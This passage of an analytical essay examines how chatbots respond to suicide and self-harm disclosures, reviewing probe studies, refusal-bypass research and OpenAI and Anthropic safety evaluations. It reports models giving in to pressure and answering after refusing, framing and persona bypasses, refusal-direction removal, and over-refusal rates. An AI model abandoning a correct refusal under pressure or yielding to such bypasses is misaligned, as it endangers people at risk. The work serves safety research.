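A model that treated every mention of suicide as a disclosure would avoid most of these mistakes but make others. Even clinicians can't predict who will act on suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Someone labelled low-risk may act on thoughts they never voiced, and someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress and may suffer from being treated as if they were. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, which most chatbots have no information about. The 9% in the example should therefore be read as the chance that the user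 needs particular care, not that they will come to harm.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, provides the clearest evidence that a chatbot can pull back from someone in distress. Its researchers tested one open model, OLMo-2-32b, using statements they wrote for five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors one at a time in random order. Forty practising clinicians and three trainees put these statements into their own words and marked each of the model's 829 replies for five features of a good response.

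The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies. It invited the user to keep talking about the problem in just 14%, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the user mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh, even though the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk over those turns.

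The researchers consider this a hazard in itself. Someone may turn to a chatbot to say things they can't say to the people around them, and could take its withdrawal as a sign of stigma. They cite earlier research that found that asking people about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that interventions work better when they address suicide directly. But the study tested only one model on five sequences of disclosures, so the rates may not apply to other chatbots. The invitations were also rare to begin with, and each turn added a new disclosure, so the fall could partly reflect the length of the conversation.

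The study measured whether the model invited users to talk, not whether it withheld dangerous information. A model can withhold that information and still ask how the user is feeling. The withdrawal that worried the clinicians is therefore a reason to train models to stay in the conversation, but only a weak reason to let them provide the information after a disclosure. If a model withholds only the dangerous part, a student it wrongly flags loses some detail, and someone in distress still gets a reply they can respond to.

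### Users who disclose nothing

A rule that gets stricter after a user discloses an intention to self-harm can't help someone who never discloses it, as Schoene and Canca concede. In the Bayesian example, the model would put the risk at 0.05% for a user who gave only a benign purpose, and would answer. Answering would be wrong if the user were hiding an intention to self-harm. Better reasoning about context wouldn't solve this, since the conversation would contain no sign of that intention.

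The rule could make matters worse if people learned to avoid triggering it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If a chatbot responds to a disclosure coldly or ends the conversation, some users will probably not disclose again, and the model will lose its best evidence of risk. The rule works only if people still benefit from disclosing.

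Schoene and Canca give a reason to want the rule despite the gap: slowing someone down between the thought and the act can protect them when they might act on impulse. A determined user could get around the safeguard by starting again, but it may still help someone who has just told the chatbot how they feel and isn't trying to evade it.

They also suggest giving some users wider access based on their credentials. This would replace a claim that anyone can make with one that a company can check, and it would suit clinicians and academic researchers. But novelists and worried relatives have no credentials to show, and a clinician can be at risk too. For everyone else, the main protection against undisclosed risk is a limit on what the model will give anyone, such as OpenAI's ban on detailed steps.

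### When a model sets aside a clear disclosure

Ambiguity can excuse a model for answering a stranger's research question, but it is a poor excuse when the user has said they intend to hurt themselves and never taken it back. None of the policies described here permits a model to answer in that case. In an account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something very different after signs of distress. The company trains ChatGPT to notice this, refuse the request and guide the user towards support, while trying not to overreact in ordinary conversations. If a model still lets an academic purpose override a clear disclosure, its training has failed to teach it the policy.

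This would be a training fault even if the refusals weren't shallow in either sense discussed so far. Schoene and Canca favor the guess that the models gave the academic purpose too much weight, which would be a fault of this kind.

The behaviour of the paid version of ChatGPT in the study is even harder to explain as a judgement about context. It refused, then continued when the user repeated an academic purpose they had given several messages earlier. Someone at risk can repeat a claim about as easily as anyone else, so by Bayes' rule the repetition should hardly have changed the estimated risk. Even a poor assessment of the evidence would have given little reason to change the answer.

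This was a single conversation, and the change could have been chance. But it looks more like giving in to pressure than a difficult judgement. Anthropic lists abandoning correct positions under pressure among the signs of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If sycophancy was the cause, clearer policies on research and fiction would not have prevented the failure, because the model had already refused and only needed to keep refusing.

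## Whether models recognise the danger and answer anyway

A model that gives in to pressure has presumably detected some reason to refuse. Researchers can partly check this in open models, whose internal activations hold traces of what they have detected in a conversation. The answer would help distinguish between the three explanations. If a new stated purpose makes a model miss the danger, that would support the surface-cue view. If the model recognises the danger and complies anyway, that would fit the first-words view, or a model that gives the purpose too much weight.

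A request can be dangerous because of what a full answer would contain, or because the person asking is at risk. Most research on models' internal signals concerns the first kind of danger.

### What a probe can and cannot show

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates that list at every layer of the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers run the model on examples they have already labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. They then fit weights so that the following score comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones:

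score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe doesn't change the model. Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

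Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four small models to detect social media posts about self-harm. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.97 on one set of posts but only 0.70 to 0.82 on another, which contained more figurative language. On the harder set, the probes tended to miss self-harm posts that used metaphor or had a legal or news context. They also wrongly flagged advocacy posts and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A research or fictional framing supplies similar context, so a probe would need to be most reliable in these cases.

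A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something other than harm. The research post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* warns that superficial wording cues can make a probe look accurate on data like its training set. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), average probe accuracy fell from 90% on familiar kinds of data to 65% on unfamiliar ones.

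A low score is ambiguous too. Kwon cites Doda's finding that probes at the last token miss many bypasses because the evidence is at earlier tokens. In a long conversation, a disclosure of risk might be barely detectable at the end of the latest message but still be available to the model when it writes its reply.

### A strong harm signal and no refusal

A July 2026 study by Kwon, an independent researcher, is the clearest demonstration that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Kwon trained a probe to distinguish plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then used a known technique to bypass the models' usual refusals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Across four models from three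 families, the average for answered requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

As Kwon states plainly, the signal was bound to survive, because Kwon's technique left the request unchanged and the probe measured it at the end of the request, before the technique had any effect. The signal's initial strength is the informative result, because it means weak recognition can't explain why the models complied.

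The harm signal still affected whether the model refused. With a weaker version of the technique, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm score predicted which ones it refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. The length of the request and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. When Kwon strengthened the harm signal during the reply, refusal returned in 48% of cases, compared with 14% when Kwon added a random direction of the same size. Strengthening the signal over only the first half of the reply worked as well as strengthening it throughout, while strengthening it over only the second half did almost nothing. This is consistent with the evidence that refusal is concentrated early in a reply.

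The model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began seems to be most of what overpowered the signal. The effect is probably not specific to safety, because Kwon found that a base model, which has no refusal training to suppress, depended on the early part of the reply in a similar way.

Kwon found that refusal depends more on harm than on alarming wording, using a two-by-two test with 120 requests in each group for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model refused every harmful request, which left no room to see a small effect of wording, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often.

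| Request | Refused by Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harm score in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refused by SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 100% | 0.98 | 66% |
| Harmful, no alarming wording | 100% | 0.98 | 59% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 59% | 0.23 | 12% |
| Harmless, plain wording | 8% | 0.04 | – |

Removing the alarming words lowered SmolLM2's refusals by seven points, while the gap between harmful and harmless requests was far larger. This is evidence against a crude version of the surface-cue view, in which models react to keywords and little else. The gap between 59% and 8% probably overstates the effect of wording on harmless requests, because the two groups came from different datasets. The harmful requests without alarming words still made their purpose fairly clear and weren't framed as research or fiction, so the test provides little evidence about models that misread a disguised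 purpose.

Kwon tested 24 sets of requests in which the right answer depended on the user's apparent intent rather than the subject. The technique turned every refusal into compliance, while the model's internal reading of intent stayed the same. This test is closer to the problem of stated purpose, but it involved one model and a small sample, and the reading again could not have changed.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The main models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, although refusal also fell from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion. The probe was also sensitive to phrasing, with an average score of 0.97 on harmful requests like those in its training data and 0.49 on unsafe requests worded differently. When Kwon added another source of training data, the probe caught more unsafe requests, but it also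 wrongly flagged 64% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, up from 12%.

Kwon's measurements may not apply to framing bypasses, mainly because a new stated purpose changes the request itself. Kwon notes that techniques which change the prompt weaken or displace the harm signal, so a reframed request could leave a model with a much fainter signal than the ones Kwon measured.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

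The idea that refusal has an identifiable internal signal goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed refusal directions by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, as Goel and colleagues later did. They tested directions from many layers and positions and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

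The harmful requests in that comparison were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could have represented harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

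Zhao and colleagues added a causal test, because grouping alone doesn't show that the first signal represents harm. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same push tends to make a model refuse the request without the added question. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect what the model does without changing its assessment of the request.

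Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. If that holds for self-harm, a probe trained on weapons and fraud may detect danger poorly in self-harm requests, even where refusal works as usual.

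Zhao and colleagues also found that some bypass methods reduce the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. They built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on requests reworded to be persuasive, which are probably their closest cases to a framing bypass. In a Qwen2 model, the detector classified 75% of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. This suggests that the harm signal often remained after persuasive rewording. In the other quarter, the signal was missing or the detector failed to pick it up.

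### What tying the two signals together changed

Other kinds of rewording can suppress the harm signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared both signals at the end of the prompt for three categories of successful bypass in Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewriting the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Disguising the request as computer code lowered both. The rewriting result is hard to explain simply, because the model complied despite an active refusal signal.

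Chua and colleagues then measured both signals during the reply. With the persona and the rewritten requests, the signals became strong while the model was producing harmful text. With the code disguise, they recovered only partly. A model can thus fail to detect the danger in a request but detect it in its own answer, too late to change course. Whether a model recognises the danger may therefore depend on whether the signals are measured at the request or a few sentences into the reply.

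Their remedy, HARC, trains a model so that both signals are active on harmful requests. The main part of the loss for a harmful request is:

loss = max(0, m − c_harm) + max(0, m − c_refusal)

Each c is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and one of the two directions, and m is the target level. If m were 0.5, with similarities of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would push up only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises either signal when it is above zero. Similar terms apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Other terms train the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original model's.

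Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary supervised refusal training on the same examples. Bypass success is the average over four methods, over-refusal is the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, and the last column is the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model and training | Bypass success | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
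| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the fall in bypass success. HARC's more distinctive achievement is to go further without making the models refuse more harmless questions. (On a second over-refusal test, Llama's rate did rise slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%.)

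HARC's loss has separate terms for recognition of harm and for refusal. It strengthens both, and either change could have produced the improvement, so the result doesn't quite establish that the original problem was a broken link between the two.

HARC was weakest against the code disguise, lowering its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that this kind of training amplifies an existing harm signal, and these requests produced almost none. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate fell further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, but the other three methods achieved under 1%. HARC might therefore do little against an academic framing of self-harm if the framing mostly erases the danger signal, but it looks promising if the signal survives. Chua and colleagues tested general harmful requests and didn't try bypasses designed with HARC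 in mind. They also found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

### Noticing distress and responding to it

None of these experiments measured whether a model had recognised that the user was at risk. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the study from the AI data company Scale AI that Nix described in TIME magazine, provides better behavioural evidence on that question. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and, for each one, a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three AI judges scored 25 models against the checklists.

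The headline measure is a conditional rate:

gap = P(reply misses at least one item on getting help | reply meets every item on recognising the crisis)

The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations and missed at least one item on getting help in 12,824 of them, or 35.3%. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help despite missing an item, although in some the route appeared earlier but not in the final reply. The other 5.5% offered none. Applied to the 35.3%, that is roughly 2% of the conversations with full recognition. TIME's summary, that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to help, makes the problem sound worse than this. Most of the gap consists of incomplete or generic guidance, such as replies that left out the service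 or safety step a clinician had specified.

Another experiment in *DistressBench* tested whether models were unable to write the better reply. For each item a model had missed, Rein and colleagues showed it its own reply alongside one that met the item and asked which was the better message to send. They also showed it the item and asked which reply met it. Items where the model could identify the right reply but didn't consider it better accounted for 85.0% of the lost score, weighted by importance. Items where it couldn't tell the two replies apart accounted for 4.1%. The models seem to disagree with the clinicians about what makes a good reply. Part of this disagreement was about style, since models preferred the alternative in 10.4% of cases when it came from a clinician's reference and in 34.0% when it came from another model.

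Models vary in how well they recognise danger. The median model met 82.5% of the recognition items, while Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%. Axios reported that leading models missed subtle signs in mpathic's tests and had trouble when risk unfolded slowly over a conversation. Missed danger is therefore a plausible cause of failures when a user only hints at risk, but a less plausible one after an explicit disclosure, at least for the stronger models.

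Goel and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of recognition. They gave models social media posts, sometimes with labels identifying what each post expressed and sometimes with a protocol that clinicians had helped to write. The labels made models more likely to engage but didn't reliably make their replies less risky, and sometimes made them riskier, so recognising distress evidently isn't enough for a model to respond safely. The protocol consistently reduced both risk and refusal.

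These studies show that models can recognise danger and still give too little help, for example by leaving out a crisis service. A framing bypass is a different failure, in which the model answers a reframed request with information it should have withheld. One can occur without the other, as in Transluce's evaluation, where some replies offered support but also included harmful content.

### The missing experiment

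No published study appears to have probed for user risk before and after a reframing in a conversation about self-harm. Such a study would need one probe for the user's risk and another for the danger of the request. The training data for the user-risk probe would have to include messages from researchers, novelists and worried relatives who use the same words as people at risk, so that the probe doesn't just learn the vocabulary of suicide. Clinicians would label the conversations, and the experimenters would hold back some kinds of framing for testing.

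They would then take a conversation in which the user has disclosed a risk and the model has refused a request, and add either a message that gives the request a benign purpose or a neutral message of similar length. The neutral message would test whether the signal fades just because the conversation has moved on. They would apply the probes after the disclosure, at the end of the added message and at several points in the reply, in case the signal remains at earlier tokens or returns late.

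| User-risk signal after the new purpose | Refusal signal | Likely explanation if the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falls sharply | Falls | The framing hides the danger from the model |
| Stays high | Falls | The model registers the danger, but the purpose outweighs it or changes how the reply begins |
| Stays high | Stays high | Something during the reply overrides the refusal |

A stated purpose is some evidence about the user, as the Bayes' rule example showed, so a small fall in the risk signal would be reasonable. To judge the size of the fall, the researchers would need clinicians' estimates of how much the stated purpose should reassure anyone. They would also need a causal check like Kwon's, strengthening the user-risk signal after the reframing to see whether the model withheld the information again. They could use a random direction as one control, and test ordinary research questions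 from users who had disclosed nothing to see whether strengthening the signal also caused over-refusal.

Outsiders could run this only on models whose weights are available. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 would be good candidates, because stating a benign purpose greatly increased their rates of harmful replies in the tests by Stamatis and colleagues.

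## The case for safeguards built specifically for self-harm

Developers can try to prevent framing bypasses without knowing exactly how they work. They can train a model on conversations about self-harm, ask clinicians to judge its replies, and add protections to the product in case the model fails. This approach makes sense if self-harm differs from other harmful subjects in ways that affect the design of a safeguard, and there are good reasons to think it does. It is less certain how well the approach has worked, because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models.

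### How self-harm differs from other kinds of misuse

General robustness work usually assumes an attacker who wants a harmful answer and will keep trying until a model gives one. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. That standard makes sense for weapons, where a single success could be disastrous. But with self-harm, the person asking is often the person at risk, and they may ask only once or twice, with no plan for getting around a refusal.

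An imperfect safeguard does much more for someone like this than it does against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that a single request gets a harmful reply, from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who asks twice then has a 4.9% chance of getting a harmful reply, down from 9.8%. An attacker who tries 50 times still has a 72% chance, down from 92%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, and some people at risk do persist. But a safeguard that barely hinders an attacker could still protect many others. ChatGPT alone has conversations about suicide with roughly a million people a week, according to the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.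 If one in a thousand of them got a harmful reply, that would be a thousand people a week.

Delay also matters more for self-harm. Delaying a weapons developer by an hour achieves very little, but an hour could protect someone in a suicidal crisis because, as Schoene and Canca point out, suicidal acts can be impulsive.

Targeted work can also draw on clinical knowledge that general refusal training lacks. Anthropic (2026) assessed a model it released in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Its reviewers found that the model often suggested substitute behaviours to people with an urge to self-harm. This advice may sound caring, but clinicians disagree about it, and Anthropic notes that nobody has shown that it reduces the urge. The model was also more likely than its predecessor to offer a diagnosis that the user hadn't mentioned. A model that refused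 every harmful request could still make both mistakes, and a grader without clinical knowledge might even reward them.

### Protections that are hard to undo

One simple way to build the lasting protection that Schoene and Canca want after a disclosure would be a rule like this:

cₜ = max(sₜ, d × cₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the level of caution after message t, sₜ is the risk score of that message alone, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly caution fades. Suppose a user says they intend to self-harm, which scores 0.9, and then says the question is academic in a message that scores 0.1. With d at 0.95, caution falls only to about 0.86, and it takes 12 such messages to fall below 0.5. Repeating the academic purpose, which was enough to change the paid version of ChatGPT's response, lowers caution no faster than any other low-risk message would.

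These numbers are invented, and choosing d involves a compromise. If d is 1, caution never fades, and a novelist who typed a line of dialogue without explaining it would face restrictions for the rest of the conversation. If d is much lower, someone could send a few trivial messages and try again, so caution should probably fade with time rather than with the number of messages. The rule also depends on the accuracy of s, since an undetected hint has no effect. The rule's main advantage is that developers could run it in software around the model, where it wouldn't depend on the model's refusal training. When caution is high, the model could withhold only the dangerous details and keep talking.

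OpenAI already uses a similar idea for other subjects. It trained GPT-6 Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI describes this as a protection against dual-use risks, which come from knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and doesn't mention self-harm there.

Schoene and Canca's other proposal, wider access for people with suitable credentials, also has precedents. OpenAI lets eligible users do authorised defensive security work with fewer refusals, and in June 2026 Anthropic was introducing a programme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology. A credential helps with the main worry in those fields, whether the user is an attacker, but the main worry with self-harm is the user's state of mind, which no employer can vouch for. Access by role would therefore work best combined with the disclosure rule, so that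 a verified clinician who disclosed an intention to self-harm would lose the extra access.

### OpenAI's record

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of a model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its filter had missed some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. In a long conversation, the model's safety training and the filter could therefore fail at the same time.

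On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that the update reduced undesirable responses in this area by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test scores for the August and October versions. Each score is the share of outputs that an automated grader judged acceptable under OpenAI's policies.

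| Test | August | October | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | −47% |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | −44% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | −95% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 | −58% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.720 | 0.800 | −29% |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | +12% |

The largest gain was on the mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania rather than self-harm. Failures on the two self-harm tests fell by a little under half, but that is not clearly more than the improvement on subjects outside the update's stated aims. Failures on exploitative sexual content, for example, fell by 58%. Some of the progress on self-harm may therefore have come from changes that made the model safer in general.

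OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This also favours new models somewhat, because a new model that was no better overall but had different weak spots would tend to score higher than the models whose failures were used to build the test. This advantage is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.273 to 0.926, but it could account for part of a smaller gain.

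OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the hard tests are typically very long conversations containing bad replies from earlier models. They therefore resemble recovery tests, in which a model must continue a conversation that has already gone wrong. They are suitable for checking the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August, but they measure how well a model corrects an earlier mistake more than how often it would make the first one.

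GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, scored slightly below the October update on mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements from live use showed no clear change for self-harm, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in them. Undesirable replies are too rare in live use for a small trial to measure precisely.

OpenAI's next major change addressed risk spread over several conversations. A user might hint at suicidal thoughts in one conversation and ask a related question in another that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health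 experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

Safety summaries bring ChatGPT closer to the lasting protection that Schoene and Canca want, because it may still take a disclosure into account after the user starts a new conversation. They also create a sensitive record, and a mistake in it could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday chats.

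According to OpenAI, the May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the risk was spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe. But the starting rate can't have been above about 67%, because a 50% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. (If OpenAI means percentage points, the limit is 50%.) So before the updates, at least a third of ChatGPT's replies in the long conversations, which were deliberately difficult, fell short of the intended safe response.

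OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave more detailed scores in August. The standard test judges a model's final reply in a fixed conversation. In the simulated conversations, an artificial user responds to what the model writes. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy.

| Model | Standard self-harm test | Simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 | 0.816 |
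| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.932 | 0.911 |

Between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate in simulated conversations tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9% of messages, while the standard score barely changed, so the standard test alone would have missed the problem. OpenAI calls the increase a statistically significant regression, but it saw no matching increase in undesirable replies during live trials. It released the model and said it would keep investigating the discrepancy after launch. Because OpenAI changes its tests and graders over time, the similar standard scores for self-harm intent in October 2025 (0.933) and for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.934) don't rule out improvement in between.

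GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated self-harm conversations. OpenAI also tested it on conversations in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange, both with and without safety information from other conversations, and it improved significantly in every version of that test.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors in simulated self-harm conversations, although they were far more resistant to deliberate attacks. GPT-6 Sol refused 90.5% of attack prompts about severe violence, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the gain. The results are still some of the best evidence for safeguards built specifically for self-harm, because they suggest that a large improvement in general robustness may do little for those conversations.

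### Anthropic's record

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to handle conversations about self-harm. It defines a good reply using feedback from people, advice from in-house experts and its own ideas about Claude's character. On its consumer site, Claude.ai, it also adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions for every conversation. A safety classifier scans conversations and can trigger a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional but doesn't block a harmful reply. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so calling a request fiction shouldn't stop the banner from appearing.

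Anthropic's recovery test uses real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had sometimes responded badly in these conversations. The researchers had a newer model continue each conversation from partway through and judged whether it changed course.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Recovery test |
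|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models score almost the same on single messages, but the best and worst are 55 percentage points apart on recovery. This fits the idea that a model can refuse plain requests reliably and still be poor at changing course once something has gone wrong. (Qi and colleagues tested recovery within a single reply, whereas Anthropic tested it between replies.) The gap also suggests that developers can greatly improve recovery. However, scores are not directly comparable across columns. Opus 4.5 scored higher on recovery than on longer conversations, even though Anthropic considers the recovery test harder.

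Anthropic also tested recovery from sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. This test used a broad set of older conversations, whereas the self-harm test used ones selected for inappropriate replies. Many of the sycophancy conversations may have needed less correction, so the gap between 91% and 10% doesn't measure how much recovery varies by topic.

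The models' ranking is more informative, because Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5 on self-harm but worse on sycophancy, which would be surprising if recovery were a single general skill. Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 because users can find it excessive. Opus 4.5 also scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in new conversations, so avoiding a fault from the start doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from it. If giving in when a user repeats an academic purpose is a form of sycophancy, as the paid ChatGPT's behaviour suggested, then self-harm training may suppress a tendency that remains strong in other areas.

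Later Claude models did worse without the system prompt. The table gives the share of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm in which each model responded appropriately throughout, with Anthropic's margins of error.

| Model | Without a system prompt | With the Claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
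| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 regressed from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that scored 70% (±13) without a system prompt. Fable 5 scored 12 points lower, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points if Anthropic's figures are 95% intervals, so the scores alone don't establish a regression. However, Anthropic's reviewers read the conversations and judged Fable 5 slightly weaker overall, so it probably did get worse by an uncertain amount. The scores also don't show a fall from Opus 4.5's 86%, because Anthropic had updated its tests.

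The system prompt had a much clearer effect, raising Fable 5's score by 38 points, far more than the margin of error. Before release, Anthropic added instructions to address the faults its reviewers found. These made the model less likely to suggest substitute behaviours or offer a diagnosis, and partly corrected its tendency to endorse avoiding professional help. They had less effect on replies that treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic is considering further training to address those.

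Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described a fault closer to a framing bypass. In some tests, the user showed a sign of distress early on, then asked about something that looked unrelated but could draw out dangerous information. Sonnet 5 identified the risk about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but it acted on that risk less consistently later and more often gave details that could help someone harm themselves. The system prompt reduced this problem too. If instructions alone can do that, the model evidently had the information it needed, and the fault lay more in using that information than in noticing the danger.

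The self-harm sections of the Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 system cards don't include a recovery test, so they don't show whether these models also score high, as Opus 4.5 did. The omission is unfortunate because earlier models' recovery scores differed sharply.

### Whether targeted fixes only chase failures

One objection to targeted work is that it fixes the last known failure but not its underlying cause. Some evidence supports this. Part of OpenAI's June 2026 gain disappeared with the next model, and Claude models that did very well on single messages still needed a revised system prompt in longer conversations. If training had removed a general cause of these failures, the gains should have lasted better.

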